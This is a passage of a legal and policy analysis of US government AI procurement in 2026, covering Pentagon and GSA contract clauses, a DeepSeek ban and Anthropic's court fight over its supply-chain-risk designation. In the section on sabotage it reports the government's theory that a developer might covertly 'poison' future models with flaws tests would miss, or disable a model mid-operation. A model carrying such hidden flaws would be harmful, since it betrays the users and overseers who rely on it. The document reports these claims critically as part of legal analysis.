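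Even under a clause permitting every lawful use, a model could refuse some requests. The Pentagon sought to limit such refusals by asking OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the wording came from a draft, that the company had rejected it and that the final contract left it out. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document containing the wording was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. None of the released files was marked as a draft. Until the government produces an undisputed final contract, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI gave up some control over how its models respond, as well as its say over how the Pentagon uses them.

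OpenAI's safeguards may also conflict with a later policy. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that directs defence and intelligence agencies to write contracts ensuring that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system they rely on. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) reported that the memorandum also directs them, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. A cloud filter that blocks a lawful request arguably prevents use. OpenAI could reply that a filter both sides accepted at signing is part of the product, but that reply would be weaker if the company tightened the filter after a military operation it disliked.

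Hegseth's strategy included other purchasing criteria that may influence developers as much as the clause does. He made delivery of suppliers' newest models to the department within 30 days of public release a "primary procurement criterion". He also told programme managers to insist on modular systems whose parts can be swapped quickly, without the prime contractor's help. A developer's threat to leave is less serious if the department can replace its model with a competitor's in a few weeks.

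### The civilian rules

Civilian agencies buy under separate rules, starting with an OMB memorandum of April 2025, M-25-22. It tells agencies to prefer American AI, avoid depending on a single vendor, and stop vendors from training public models on non-public government data without consent. OMB's December 2025 memorandum, M-26-04, carries out the order on truthfulness and neutrality. Agencies buying a language model must get enough information, such as the developer's usage policy and technical summaries, to judge whether the model complies. The Pentagon's guidance acknowledges that a reseller usually knows less about a model than its developer does.

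A neutrality condition raises a more direct free speech concern than a data rule does. The order is easier to defend because it covers only the models the government buys. A developer could sell agencies a neutral version and train its public model however it liked. A rule about the public model would look more like the policy pledge that the Supreme Court struck down in the HIV funding case. But maintaining two versions costs money, and a developer may decide it is simpler to give everyone the government's version.

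On 6 March 2026 GSA proposed a clause for its Schedule, the catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts from which agencies buy. The draft was in some ways as sweeping as the Pentagon's. According to Baker Botts, contractors would have granted the government an irrevocable licence to use their AI "for any lawful Government purpose", regardless of their commercial terms. The draft also banned AI components made or controlled by non-US entities. CGP (2026), an association of government contractors, objected to the breadth of that ban. It asked GSA to exempt ordinary commercial tools with AI built in, and systems that help staff but do not directly produce what the agency is paying for.

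GSA extended the comment period and published a revised draft in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) described the revision as a retreat from the sweeping licence. The new draft also capped what a contractor could owe for removing a failed system and gave contractors written notice and a chance to fix problems before the government ended a contract for cause.

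The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and mainly protects government data. It applies when a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It does not apply when a contractor uses a language model only in its own internal systems. Contractors must report a material violation within 72 hours, make their best efforts to check subcontractors, and pass the clause on to those that design, develop, deploy or operate the model. The clause overrides a developer's standard terms where the two conflict.

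| Rule | Date | Buyers covered | Main demand on the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB M-25-22 | April 2025 | Civilian agencies and most non-military-system purchases | Protect government data, avoid lock-in |
| OMB M-26-04 | December 2025 | Federal agencies buying language models | Show that the model meets the truthfulness and neutrality principles |
| Hegseth's AI strategy | January 2026 | Defense Department | Allow any lawful use, deliver new models quickly |
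| NSPM-11 | June 2026 | Defence and intelligence agencies | Give up the power to block or disable the system |
| GSA clause | October 2026 | Agencies buying through GSA contracts that include it | Protect data, report violations, pass terms to subcontractors |

GSA has also bought AI very cheaply. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies a year of access for $1. Google then offered Gemini for 47 cents an agency, and xAI offered Grok for 42 cents over 18 months. At those prices a developer could refuse GSA's terms and lose almost no immediate income. But the companies clearly expect some other benefit from these deals. They may hope that federal employees get used to their models before the price goes up, or that officials will think well of them.

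### How much leverage a contract gives

Spread over two years, the $200 million ceiling on Anthropic's July 2025 defence agreement comes to about $100 million a year. By May 2026 the company's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had reportedly reached about $47 billion. The agreement therefore accounted for at most

$100 million ÷ $47,000 million ≈ 0.2%

of annual revenue. When Anthropic signed it, annualised revenue was nearer $5 billion and the share was about 2%. The government's financial leverage fell to about a tenth of what it had been in less than a year, although the contract hadn't changed. Measured by profit, the loss was smaller still. At a 20% margin, Anthropic would give up $20 million a year, a small price if its executives or employees cared strongly about the restrictions.

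The ratio covers only the direct contract, and its largest omission is probably what other defense contractors spend on Claude. Thousands of companies sell to the Defense Department, and many of them also pay for AI to write software or search documents. If they provided 5% of Anthropic's revenue, that would be $2.35 billion a year, more than 23 times the direct agreement. Most of that revenue would be safe if the government enforced its clause only on products it bought, but Anthropic could lose all of it if contractors stopped using Claude altogether, whether on government orders or because their lawyers thought it safer.

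Classified work is also hard to resume once a developer has lost it. The developer's staff need security clearances, and the government must approve its systems before they can run on classified networks. A company generally needs a government or contractor sponsor to hold a clearance for its facilities, so if it loses its contracts, it can eventually lose that clearance too. Meanwhile its competitors learn what military users need, sometimes by working closely with them. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* by The Intercept shows that four AI companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", with their engineers helping to decide how the military would use the technology.

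The effect on reputation is harder to measure. A bank may take Pentagon approval as evidence that a model is secure, but some consumers prefer a developer that has turned the Pentagon down, as the boycott of OpenAI suggested. Access to officials also matters, especially when the same administration can delay a model's release. Anthropic might reasonably give up $100 million a year and still worry about a hostile White House, more because of the government's power as a regulator than because of its budget as a customer.

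A refusal also disadvantages the government, though it can replace Anthropic with OpenAI, Google or xAI if their models are good enough for the job. If all four developers refused the same clause, the department would have to accept restrictions, use weaker models or build its own. Each developer that accepts makes the others' refusals less effective, the reverse of the free-rider problem in voluntary schemes. Developers that agreed with each other to refuse could face an antitrust investigation.

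### Whether purchasing should set AI policy

Supporters of the any-lawful-use clause argue that elected officials and the commanders under them should decide how the military fights. A company that makes aircraft does not choose which missions they fly. A usage policy lets unelected executives make that choice, and policies can differ between companies. An intelligence analyst using three models might have to follow three sets of rules for the same task, and a vendor could change its policy during a war. The government can buy from someone else, but that helps little if it discovers a restriction after building a system around the model.

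The argument depends on the law being an adequate substitute for the vendor's restrictions. Congress has passed no general statute on autonomous weapons. The main American rules are in a Pentagon directive, which NSPM-11 required the department to update within 90 days. The Pentagon may therefore be able to expand what an any-lawful-use clause permits by rewriting its own directive. Surveillance raises a similar problem. The government can lawfully buy much of the data that companies hold about Americans, and AI makes that data far easier to combine. A developer that asks for a restriction in these areas may be trying to fill a gap in the law rather than veto something Congress approved.

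Critics of policy by contract also object to how officials make it. An agency that issues a regulation must usually publish a proposal, take comments and explain its decision, and a court can review the result. GSA took comments on its AI clause, but through its process for updating catalogue contracts. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) contrasted this with traditional rulemaking and warned that the comment period was very short. GSA put the final clause into force before the formal rulemaking that is due to follow. The comments still made a difference, since the broad licence disappeared between March and June. The public had no chance to comment on the Pentagon's agreements, many of which are public only in heavily redacted form.

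Purchasing conditions can also cover matters unrelated to the product. On 20 November 2026 Trump ordered all federal contractors to notify the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work or communications with the executive branch. Contractors must also withhold communications that officials consider privileged, according to a summary by Crowell & Moring. This could make it harder for an AI developer that sells to the government to tell Congress how the government uses its models, which Congress would need to know to write a statute.

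The government's case for setting terms through contracts is strongest when it wants control over lawful operations, because a department should not have to buy a model whose maker can stop a mission. The case is weakest when the terms are meant as rules for the whole industry. A contract cannot settle what the public should allow the military to do with AI, partly because the next administration can change the clause and a developer can decline it. The best argument for using contracts anyway is that agencies are buying AI now and need some terms on data, security and use before Congress passes any.

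### Chinese models that anyone can download

All these conditions depend on a developer wanting to sell something to the government or its suppliers. But an American company can download a model from DeepSeek or another Chinese developer and run it on its own computers without paying the developer, sending it data or signing a contract with it. The government can refuse to buy products that contain the model, but the condition then applies to the American company rather than the developer.

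On 24 July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security used a 2018 law on supply chain security to order federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those already in use, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order also covers third-party products built on DeepSeek's technology, though agencies can request exceptions. It does not cover national security systems, for which Congress had passed separate restrictions in December 2025. The department did not publish the order until October, so for almost three months a supplier using DeepSeek might not have known that the order covered its product. Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

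On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a select committee on China published a joint report on that private use. Their Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had spent seven months examining Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found that American companies chose Chinese models because the models were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that no American open-weight model matched them on price and performance. Smalley (2026) counted twelve recommendations in the report, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure.

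The chairs compared the models to equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. An early purchasing ban could prevent a repeat in systems that serve the government. However, models are harder to find than telecoms equipment, because a company can download, modify and rename a model and build it into another product. Since a contractor could therefore break the ban without knowing it, the chairs also recommended an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product.

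"Federal contract work" could also mean several things. The narrowest ban would cover only products the government receives. A broader one would include tools a contractor uses to do the work, such as a coding assistant, and the broadest would cover everything the contractor does. GSA's October clause is close to the narrowest, since it exempts language models that contractors use only internally. Contractors also don't have to pass its rules on foreign origin and control to subcontractors for fully open models, whose training data and code are public, or for certain open-source components. Many Chinese models probably don't count as fully open under GSA's definition, because their developers publish the weights but not the training data.

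A ban's effect on a company would depend heavily on how much it sells to the government. Suppose a software company saves $2 million a year by using a Chinese model and earns a 20% profit on federal sales. If it sells $3 million a year to agencies, it earns $600,000 and would do better to give up those sales than to switch models. At $20 million in sales it earns $4 million, so switching makes sense, and the break-even point is $10 million. The company could also keep the Chinese model for private customers and offer agencies a separate version, which would satisfy a narrow ban but not the broadest one. DoorDash and Airbnb, which mainly serve consumers, would have little reason to change.

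A ban could not remove the models from circulation or keep them from attackers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC, in remarks carried by Slashdot, that he thought the administration could restrict agencies and their suppliers, but he called it "ultimately impossible" to ban China's open-source models. The House chairs reported that an attacker had used a Chinese hacking tool and a DeepSeek model to breach several South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026. They also said that someone with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing could strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model.

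Purchasing can still help if the government pays for an alternative. The chairs called for an American open-weight initiative, and an agency that promised to buy such a model could give a developer a reason to build one. Private companies, including those that sell nothing to the government, could then switch to a domestic model. Switching may also become more attractive if Chinese models become harder to use. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

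## Excluding a developer from government supply chains

A developer that refuses a procurement condition loses the sales the condition covers. In early 2026 the Defense Department went further against Anthropic, labelling it a security risk, ordering Claude removed from military systems and telling defence contractors to stop doing business with the company. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in San Francisco in August and losing in Washington in September. The cases involved different statutes but largely the same facts.

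### From contract talks to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, roughly the use of weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. These limits did not worry the defence department at first. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the department had identified no supply chain risk from the company before March 2026.

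In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. Officials wanted permission for all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, though a better model might be. It also thought lawmakers had not foreseen the kind of surveillance AI makes possible, a problem that better models would worsen. Dario Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

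Amodei met Defense Secretary Hegseth on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department, and he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and every other agency. He also raised the possibility of instead using the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions.

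On 26 February Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that relied on it, such as the Defense Department, got six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

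Emil Michael, who had been negotiating the contract, dated his four-page risk assessment Monday 2 March, one business day after the posts. Hegseth signed a formal determination under 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713 on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told them to write the ban into their supplier contracts.

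### Effects on agencies, contractors and revenue

Civilian agencies began cutting off Anthropic before the formal paperwork was done. On the day of Trump's post, GSA suspended Claude on a platform it runs for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the following Monday that his department was ending all use of Anthropic's products. Leaders at Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks, and the agency that maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile sent Anthropic stop-work orders. State Department officials told staff to cancel everything with the company and remove it as a subcontractor.

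Defence contractors began looking for ways to stop relying on Claude, and some law firms advised clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a non-military agency.

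Anthropic estimated that full enforcement would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and cut its income from defence contractors and similar customers by 50% to 100%. The government offered no evidence against this estimate. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, so the estimate was never tested.

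Her injunction did not cover the designation under section 4713, because only the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit can review decisions under that statute. That court refused on 8 April to suspend the designation. Anthropic's revenue still grew quickly that spring, so most of the feared loss would probably have come from the wider bans rather than from exclusion from the department's own systems. Accounts differ on how much direct business the company lost. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary of the Washington case, says that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but government lawyers told Lin that the company's federal contracts had not yet ended.

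### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

Congress passed what is now section 3252 in 2011, after a foreign intelligence service got malware into the Defense Department's classified networks on a USB drive, as Lawfare recounted. Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Homeland Security later used against DeepSeek. Congress worded the two definitions similarly, with some changes in the later one.

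| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Defense Secretary and a few other officials | The head of any executive agency |
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions "or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
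| Harm to the system or product | Surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise degrade" its use | Surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise manipulate" its use |
| What an agency can protect | National security systems | Information technology more generally |
| Warning to the supplier | The statute requires none in advance | Notice and 30 days to respond, except in urgent cases |
| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |

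The government had two theories of how Anthropic fitted these definitions, one about its contract terms and one about sabotage. The contract theory rests on the undisputed fact that Anthropic's terms forbade some uses the department considered lawful, which Michael's memo called an attempt to gain an "operational veto". If forbidding a use counts as subverting or manipulating a system, and the supplier's motive is irrelevant, then a supplier with such terms is a supply chain risk. The department can then exclude it if exclusion is necessary for national security and no milder measure would work.

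Lin rejected the idea that an open contract term could be subversion. She read section 3252 as aimed at "covert acts or hacks" by an adversary, such as a supplier that hides malicious code in its product. The department's own 2012 instructions had described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile groups. Lin wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary of the United States by asking awkward questions or bargaining stubbornly.

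In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion under section 4713. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) is probably the fullest published account of the reasoning. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court, so its criticism is predictable, but it quotes the opinion closely. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Under those definitions, a supplier that withholds permission for a use controls its product to deny that use. The majority concluded that the statute's application depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

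Judge Karen Henderson dissented on this point. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it, and here "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage and malicious functions. Henderson also concluded from the law's history that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She thought the majority had adopted a "sterilized definition", under which a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the department finds unreasonable is certain to manipulate the product.

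The wording gives the majority some support. Congress replaced "an adversary" with "any person" and attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, so a court could reasonably infer that the other items don't require malice. But the majority's definitions cover much of ordinary business. Under them, a company that licenses design software for 50 users is controlling its product to deny its use to the 51st. Congress probably didn't want to call that a supply chain risk, so Henderson's reading is more convincing. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly objected that the majority had relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

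The two rulings on contract terms can both be correct, since section 3252 requires an adversary and section 4713 does not. Oddly, the department could then exclude a supplier for its open contract terms under section 4713, the general statute, but not under section 3252, which Congress wrote for the most sensitive military systems.

### Whether Anthropic might sabotage its models

The government's sabotage theory changed during the litigation. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during a military operation. A week later he no longer made that claim, and by the summer the government did not dispute that the company had no access to models it had delivered. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" future models with flaws that tests would miss.

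Two D.C. Circuit judges seemed to share that worry. At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas said that a model might not work as the government wanted and was "still unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The court had asked both sides to explain how Anthropic could affect its models before and after delivery, as the law firm Jones Walker noted. In September the majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk covered by the statute.

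However, every large language model is hard to inspect, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other developer's. It treated Anthropic differently because it did not trust the company. Trust matters more when a buyer cannot fully test a product, and a model is harder to test than a rifle. But the department's evidence of untrustworthiness was mostly that Anthropic had openly refused a contract term and defended its refusal in the press. A company that planned to sabotage its model would have had good reason to sign the contract and keep quiet.

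Lin also found that the department had not seriously considered anything milder than exclusion. Hegseth had to tell Congress which alternatives he had considered and why they would not work, but his six letters to congressional committees were identical and discussed none. The department's regulations required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but the assessment came from Michael, who was still negotiating with the company. Lin concluded that the designation was arbitrary and that officials had produced the reasons for it after Hegseth announced it.

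### Retaliation for speech

In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court recognised that the First Amendment protects government contractors' speech. Keen Umbehr, a rubbish hauler, said a Kansas county had ended his contract because he criticised its board. The Court used a test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), in which a school had fired a teacher over a letter to a newspaper, to weigh Umbehr's speech against the county's interests.

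Lin thought the *Pickering* test too lenient for the orders against Anthropic, because it applies when the government acts as an employer or a buyer. Under the ordinary test, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it proves it would have done the same without the speech. Lin also applied *Pickering* in case a higher court disagreed about which test to use, and Anthropic won under both tests.

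The evidence of motive was unusually direct. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Trump had called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Michael's memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk level had risen. The government argued that speech connected with a contract negotiation is unprotected. Lin rejected this, relying partly on *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court unanimously let the gun-rights group proceed with its claim that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to drop it because of its political views. The First Amendment therefore still applies when an official targets a speaker's business relationships instead of its words.

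The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about the designation under section 4713. It attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not its speech, as the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) indicates. The two courts disagree mostly about what would have happened if Anthropic had refused in private. No other developer is known to have refused privately, so neither court had a case for comparison.

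Hegseth's ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit's view. He threatened the designation if Anthropic refused a contract term, and he did not ask the company to stop talking to reporters. But Anthropic had kept the same restrictions for two years without a complaint about security, and talk of a supply chain risk began only after the dispute reached the newspapers. Anthropic's refusal could plausibly explain why the department wanted Claude out of its own systems. It much less plausibly explains why the President banned Claude at the Treasury, or why Hegseth forbade contractors from using it in unrelated work. The courts may therefore both be right about the measures each reviewed, although Lin also found retaliation in the section 3252 designation.

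Anthropic's argument would probably be weaker under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, and Lin's order does not cite the Supreme Court's HIV funding case. An any-lawful-use clause covers only the government's own use of a model. The argument would be much stronger if officials had told Anthropic to stop criticising military AI as a condition of getting a contract.

### Notice and a chance to reply

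An agency that wants to bar a company from federal contracts for misconduct normally uses a process called debarment. The agency tells the company why, gives it 30 days to respond, and usually limits the ban to three years. Trump's order had no end date and offered no way to object. In her March ruling, quoted by the legal directory Chambers, Lin called the order "a permanent debarment with absolutely no pre- or post-deprivation process".

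A company has no right to a government contract, but courts have held that due process still applies when the government both damages someone's reputation and takes away a legal right. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled for a Wisconsin woman after a police chief had notices posted in liquor shops that named her as an excessive drinker and forbade anyone to sell her alcohol. Lin reasoned that Anthropic had suffered the same kind of harm, because the government had publicly called it a danger to national security and taken away its right to compete for federal work.

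Advance notice might have changed the result in Anthropic's case. Michael's memo depended heavily on the idea that the company could interfere with Claude during an operation, and Anthropic could have corrected that in a letter. But the company learned of the memo's contents only after it sued.

Nine days before Lin ruled, the D.C. Circuit decided a similar case about Hesai, a Chinese company that makes laser sensors. It held that the Defense Department should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond before listing it as a Chinese military company. In September, however, the same court let the department exclude Anthropic, an American company, without those steps. One difference is that section 4713 lets an agency head act first and give notice later when there is an urgent national security interest. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.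 Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, described the exclusion as immediate and based on urgent grounds. The court held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the act or the Constitution, as quoted by Clearinghouse.

The urgency is difficult to reconcile with the department's other decisions. Officials had been arguing about the contract for months, and Hegseth wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude to the military for up to six more, which would be a strange choice if the company might poison its model at any moment. The department could answer that commanders already depended on Claude and that removing it overnight would have been more dangerous. That explains the slow removal, but not why the department could not give Anthropic 30 days to reply during that time.

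### The secondary boycott

A secondary boycott is an order that third parties stop dealing with the targeted company. Hegseth's post was one, because it barred every contractor, supplier and partner of the military from doing any business with Anthropic. A military shipbuilder, for example, would have broken the order by using Claude to write job advertisements.

Neither statute authorises anything like this. Section 3252 lets the department keep a supplier's products out of national security systems, including products supplied through a contractor. It does not even cover equipment that a contractor buys for its own use while carrying out a contract. Just Security also called this a "tailored" power for protecting the most sensitive military systems and found that Hegseth's statements went far beyond it.

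By the time Lin ruled, the government had conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for the boycott. Its lawyers argued that the court should therefore treat the post as if he had not meant it. Lin pointed out that Hegseth had called the decision final and effective immediately, that he had never withdrawn it, and that the government had refused to agree to an injunction against it. The department could also easily enforce the boycott by quietly no longer hiring contractors that used Claude, and those companies might never learn why.

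The boycott also raised the cost of refusing. A loss of even $2 billion in 2026 from the wider measures would have been about twenty times the most Anthropic could earn in a year from its direct agreement with the department. The two sides had been negotiating the terms of one sale, but the threat put the company's business with thousands of other customers at risk.

### Declining to buy, excluding and punishing

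The government can still stop buying from a developer. Lin's rulings did not require the department to use Claude, and left it free to end its contracts lawfully and move to a competitor. As Lawfare put it, the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor". But *Umbehr* suggests that officials could not end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President. When Lin asked the government's lawyer whether they could, the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

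Excluding a developer from sensitive systems also affects other companies' contracts, so officials need a statute that authorizes it and must follow its procedures. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, section 4713 lets an agency exclude a developer because of its contract terms, without proof of bad intent. The agency head must still find that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures would not work, but a court that defers to those findings will rarely overturn them.

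Government action becomes punishment when it targets a company's other business or its speech. No statute supported the boycott, and Lin held that the government-wide ban was retaliation imposed without due process. She did not accept Anthropic's claim that Trump also lacked the power to issue such an order. A future president might therefore be able to order every agency to stop using a developer's models, if the reasons were unrelated to speech and the developer had a chance to respond.

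### Trust in a supplier and the wider effect on industry

The government's argument about reliability is stronger than its argument about sabotage. A commander who plans an operation around a tool needs to know that it will be available for every lawful mission. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their restrictions. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but few officers would want to call a software company during an attack. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), a fellow at a pro-Trump think tank, argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

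Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a particular operation. The record does not show whether the concern was moral or technical, and the company took no action to stop the use. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

All of this gives the department a good reason to choose another model, but not an obvious reason to use its exclusion powers. The department's best argument for using them is that it also received Claude inside other companies' products, so ending its own agreement with Anthropic would not have removed the model. Ordinary debarment might not have worked either, because the rule against hiring debarred subcontractors has an exception for off-the-shelf products. Lin replied that Michael's memo never gave this as a reason. The department could also have added a contract clause forbidding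 suppliers to include Claude in what they delivered.

War strengthens the government's position in court, whatever the merits of the designation. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Defense Department obtained vital AI "during an active military conflict". Courts have reason to defer, because judges know little about military software and a mistake could cost lives. But deference suits predictions about danger better than the meaning of a word like "manipulate", which courts usually decide for themselves. The government's behaviour also made its prediction of danger harder to believe. In April, while the designation was in force, White House officials were discussing joint projects with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the National Security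 Agency, which is part of the department, had reportedly begun to deploy it.

The technology industry's larger worry is that almost every software licence restricts some uses. CCIA warned that the D.C. Circuit had turned a defence against foreign espionage into a potential means of coercing suppliers. The majority's definitions could threaten OpenAI more than they did Anthropic, because OpenAI's cloud filters can block a request. If declining to allow a use is enough to meet the statute's definition, a filter that blocks a lawful military query fits it at least as well as a usage policy does.

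Officials probably buy thousands of restricted products and have no wish to exclude the sellers, who also get some protection from the requirement of necessity. But the power to exclude can affect a negotiation even if no one uses it. A small supplier has a strong reason to accept whatever the department proposes if it knows that a disagreement over terms could end in a public security finding. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

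Anthropic attracted far more outside support than the government did. Its backers in the D.C. Circuit included 149 former judges, former service secretaries, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Thayer filed the only brief for the department. The number of briefs is weak evidence of who is right, but the support from employees of Anthropic's competitors suggests that people at other developers could imagine being in the same position.

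### The position in December 2026

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and with Lin's decision. Former defence secretary Leon Panetta and others filed briefs in support later that month, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Morse expected the court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that sided with the executive branch. But three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare. The petition also gives Anthropic more time to go to the Supreme Court, since it would have 90 days to do so after a refusal.

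The government said in August that it would appeal Lin's judgment, which would take the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It had already appealed her March injunction there, but both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the Ninth Circuit upheld Lin, the two appeals courts would disagree about whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and the Supreme Court often takes cases to settle that kind of conflict. They would not necessarily disagree about the statutes, because the definitions differ. Clearinghouse still listed the Washington case as ongoing in mid-November.

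The two rulings leave Anthropic with different rights to sell to different customers.

| Customer | Can it use Claude? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Not where the exclusion applies | The D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation |
| Defence contractor, in products it supplies to the department | Not where the exclusion applies | The same designation covers subcontracts |
| Defence contractor, in unrelated work | Yes | Lin struck down the boycott |
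| Civilian agency | Yes, if it chooses to | Lin held Trump's order unlawful |
| Private company with no defence work | Yes | No order covered it |

The hardest cases are uses of Claude that fall between a contractor's products and its unrelated work. The government's concession about software written with Claude helps contractors in these cases, but the chief information officer's March memo had applied the ban to all contracts with defence companies. A cautious contractor may decide that Claude is not worth the legal advice it would need. Anthropic would then lose the sale even though no order forbade it.

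Civilian agencies can resume buying from Anthropic but are not required to, and officials who remember Trump's post may prefer another supplier. Hegseth could withdraw the section 4713 designation at any time. The department could then buy Claude again, but it would probably still want the any-lawful-use clause that Anthropic refused in February.

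## Compelled supply and public takeover

When Hegseth gave Anthropic its deadline in February 2026, he threatened either to exclude the company or to force it to keep supplying Claude without its restrictions. Forcing it would have required the Defense Production Act of 1950. He went ahead only with the exclusion, so no court has decided whether the Act could have overridden Anthropic's refusal.

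### How the Act works

Title I of the Act lets the President require a company to accept a government order and fill it before other work, when the President considers this "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". A defence purchaser puts a priority rating on an order, and the supplier passes the rating on to its own suppliers. The Defense Department places roughly 300,000 rated orders a year, mostly with companies that welcome them. Under Commerce Department rules a supplier normally gets 15 working days to answer, or 10 if the order carries the highest rating, but Hegseth gave Anthropic three days.

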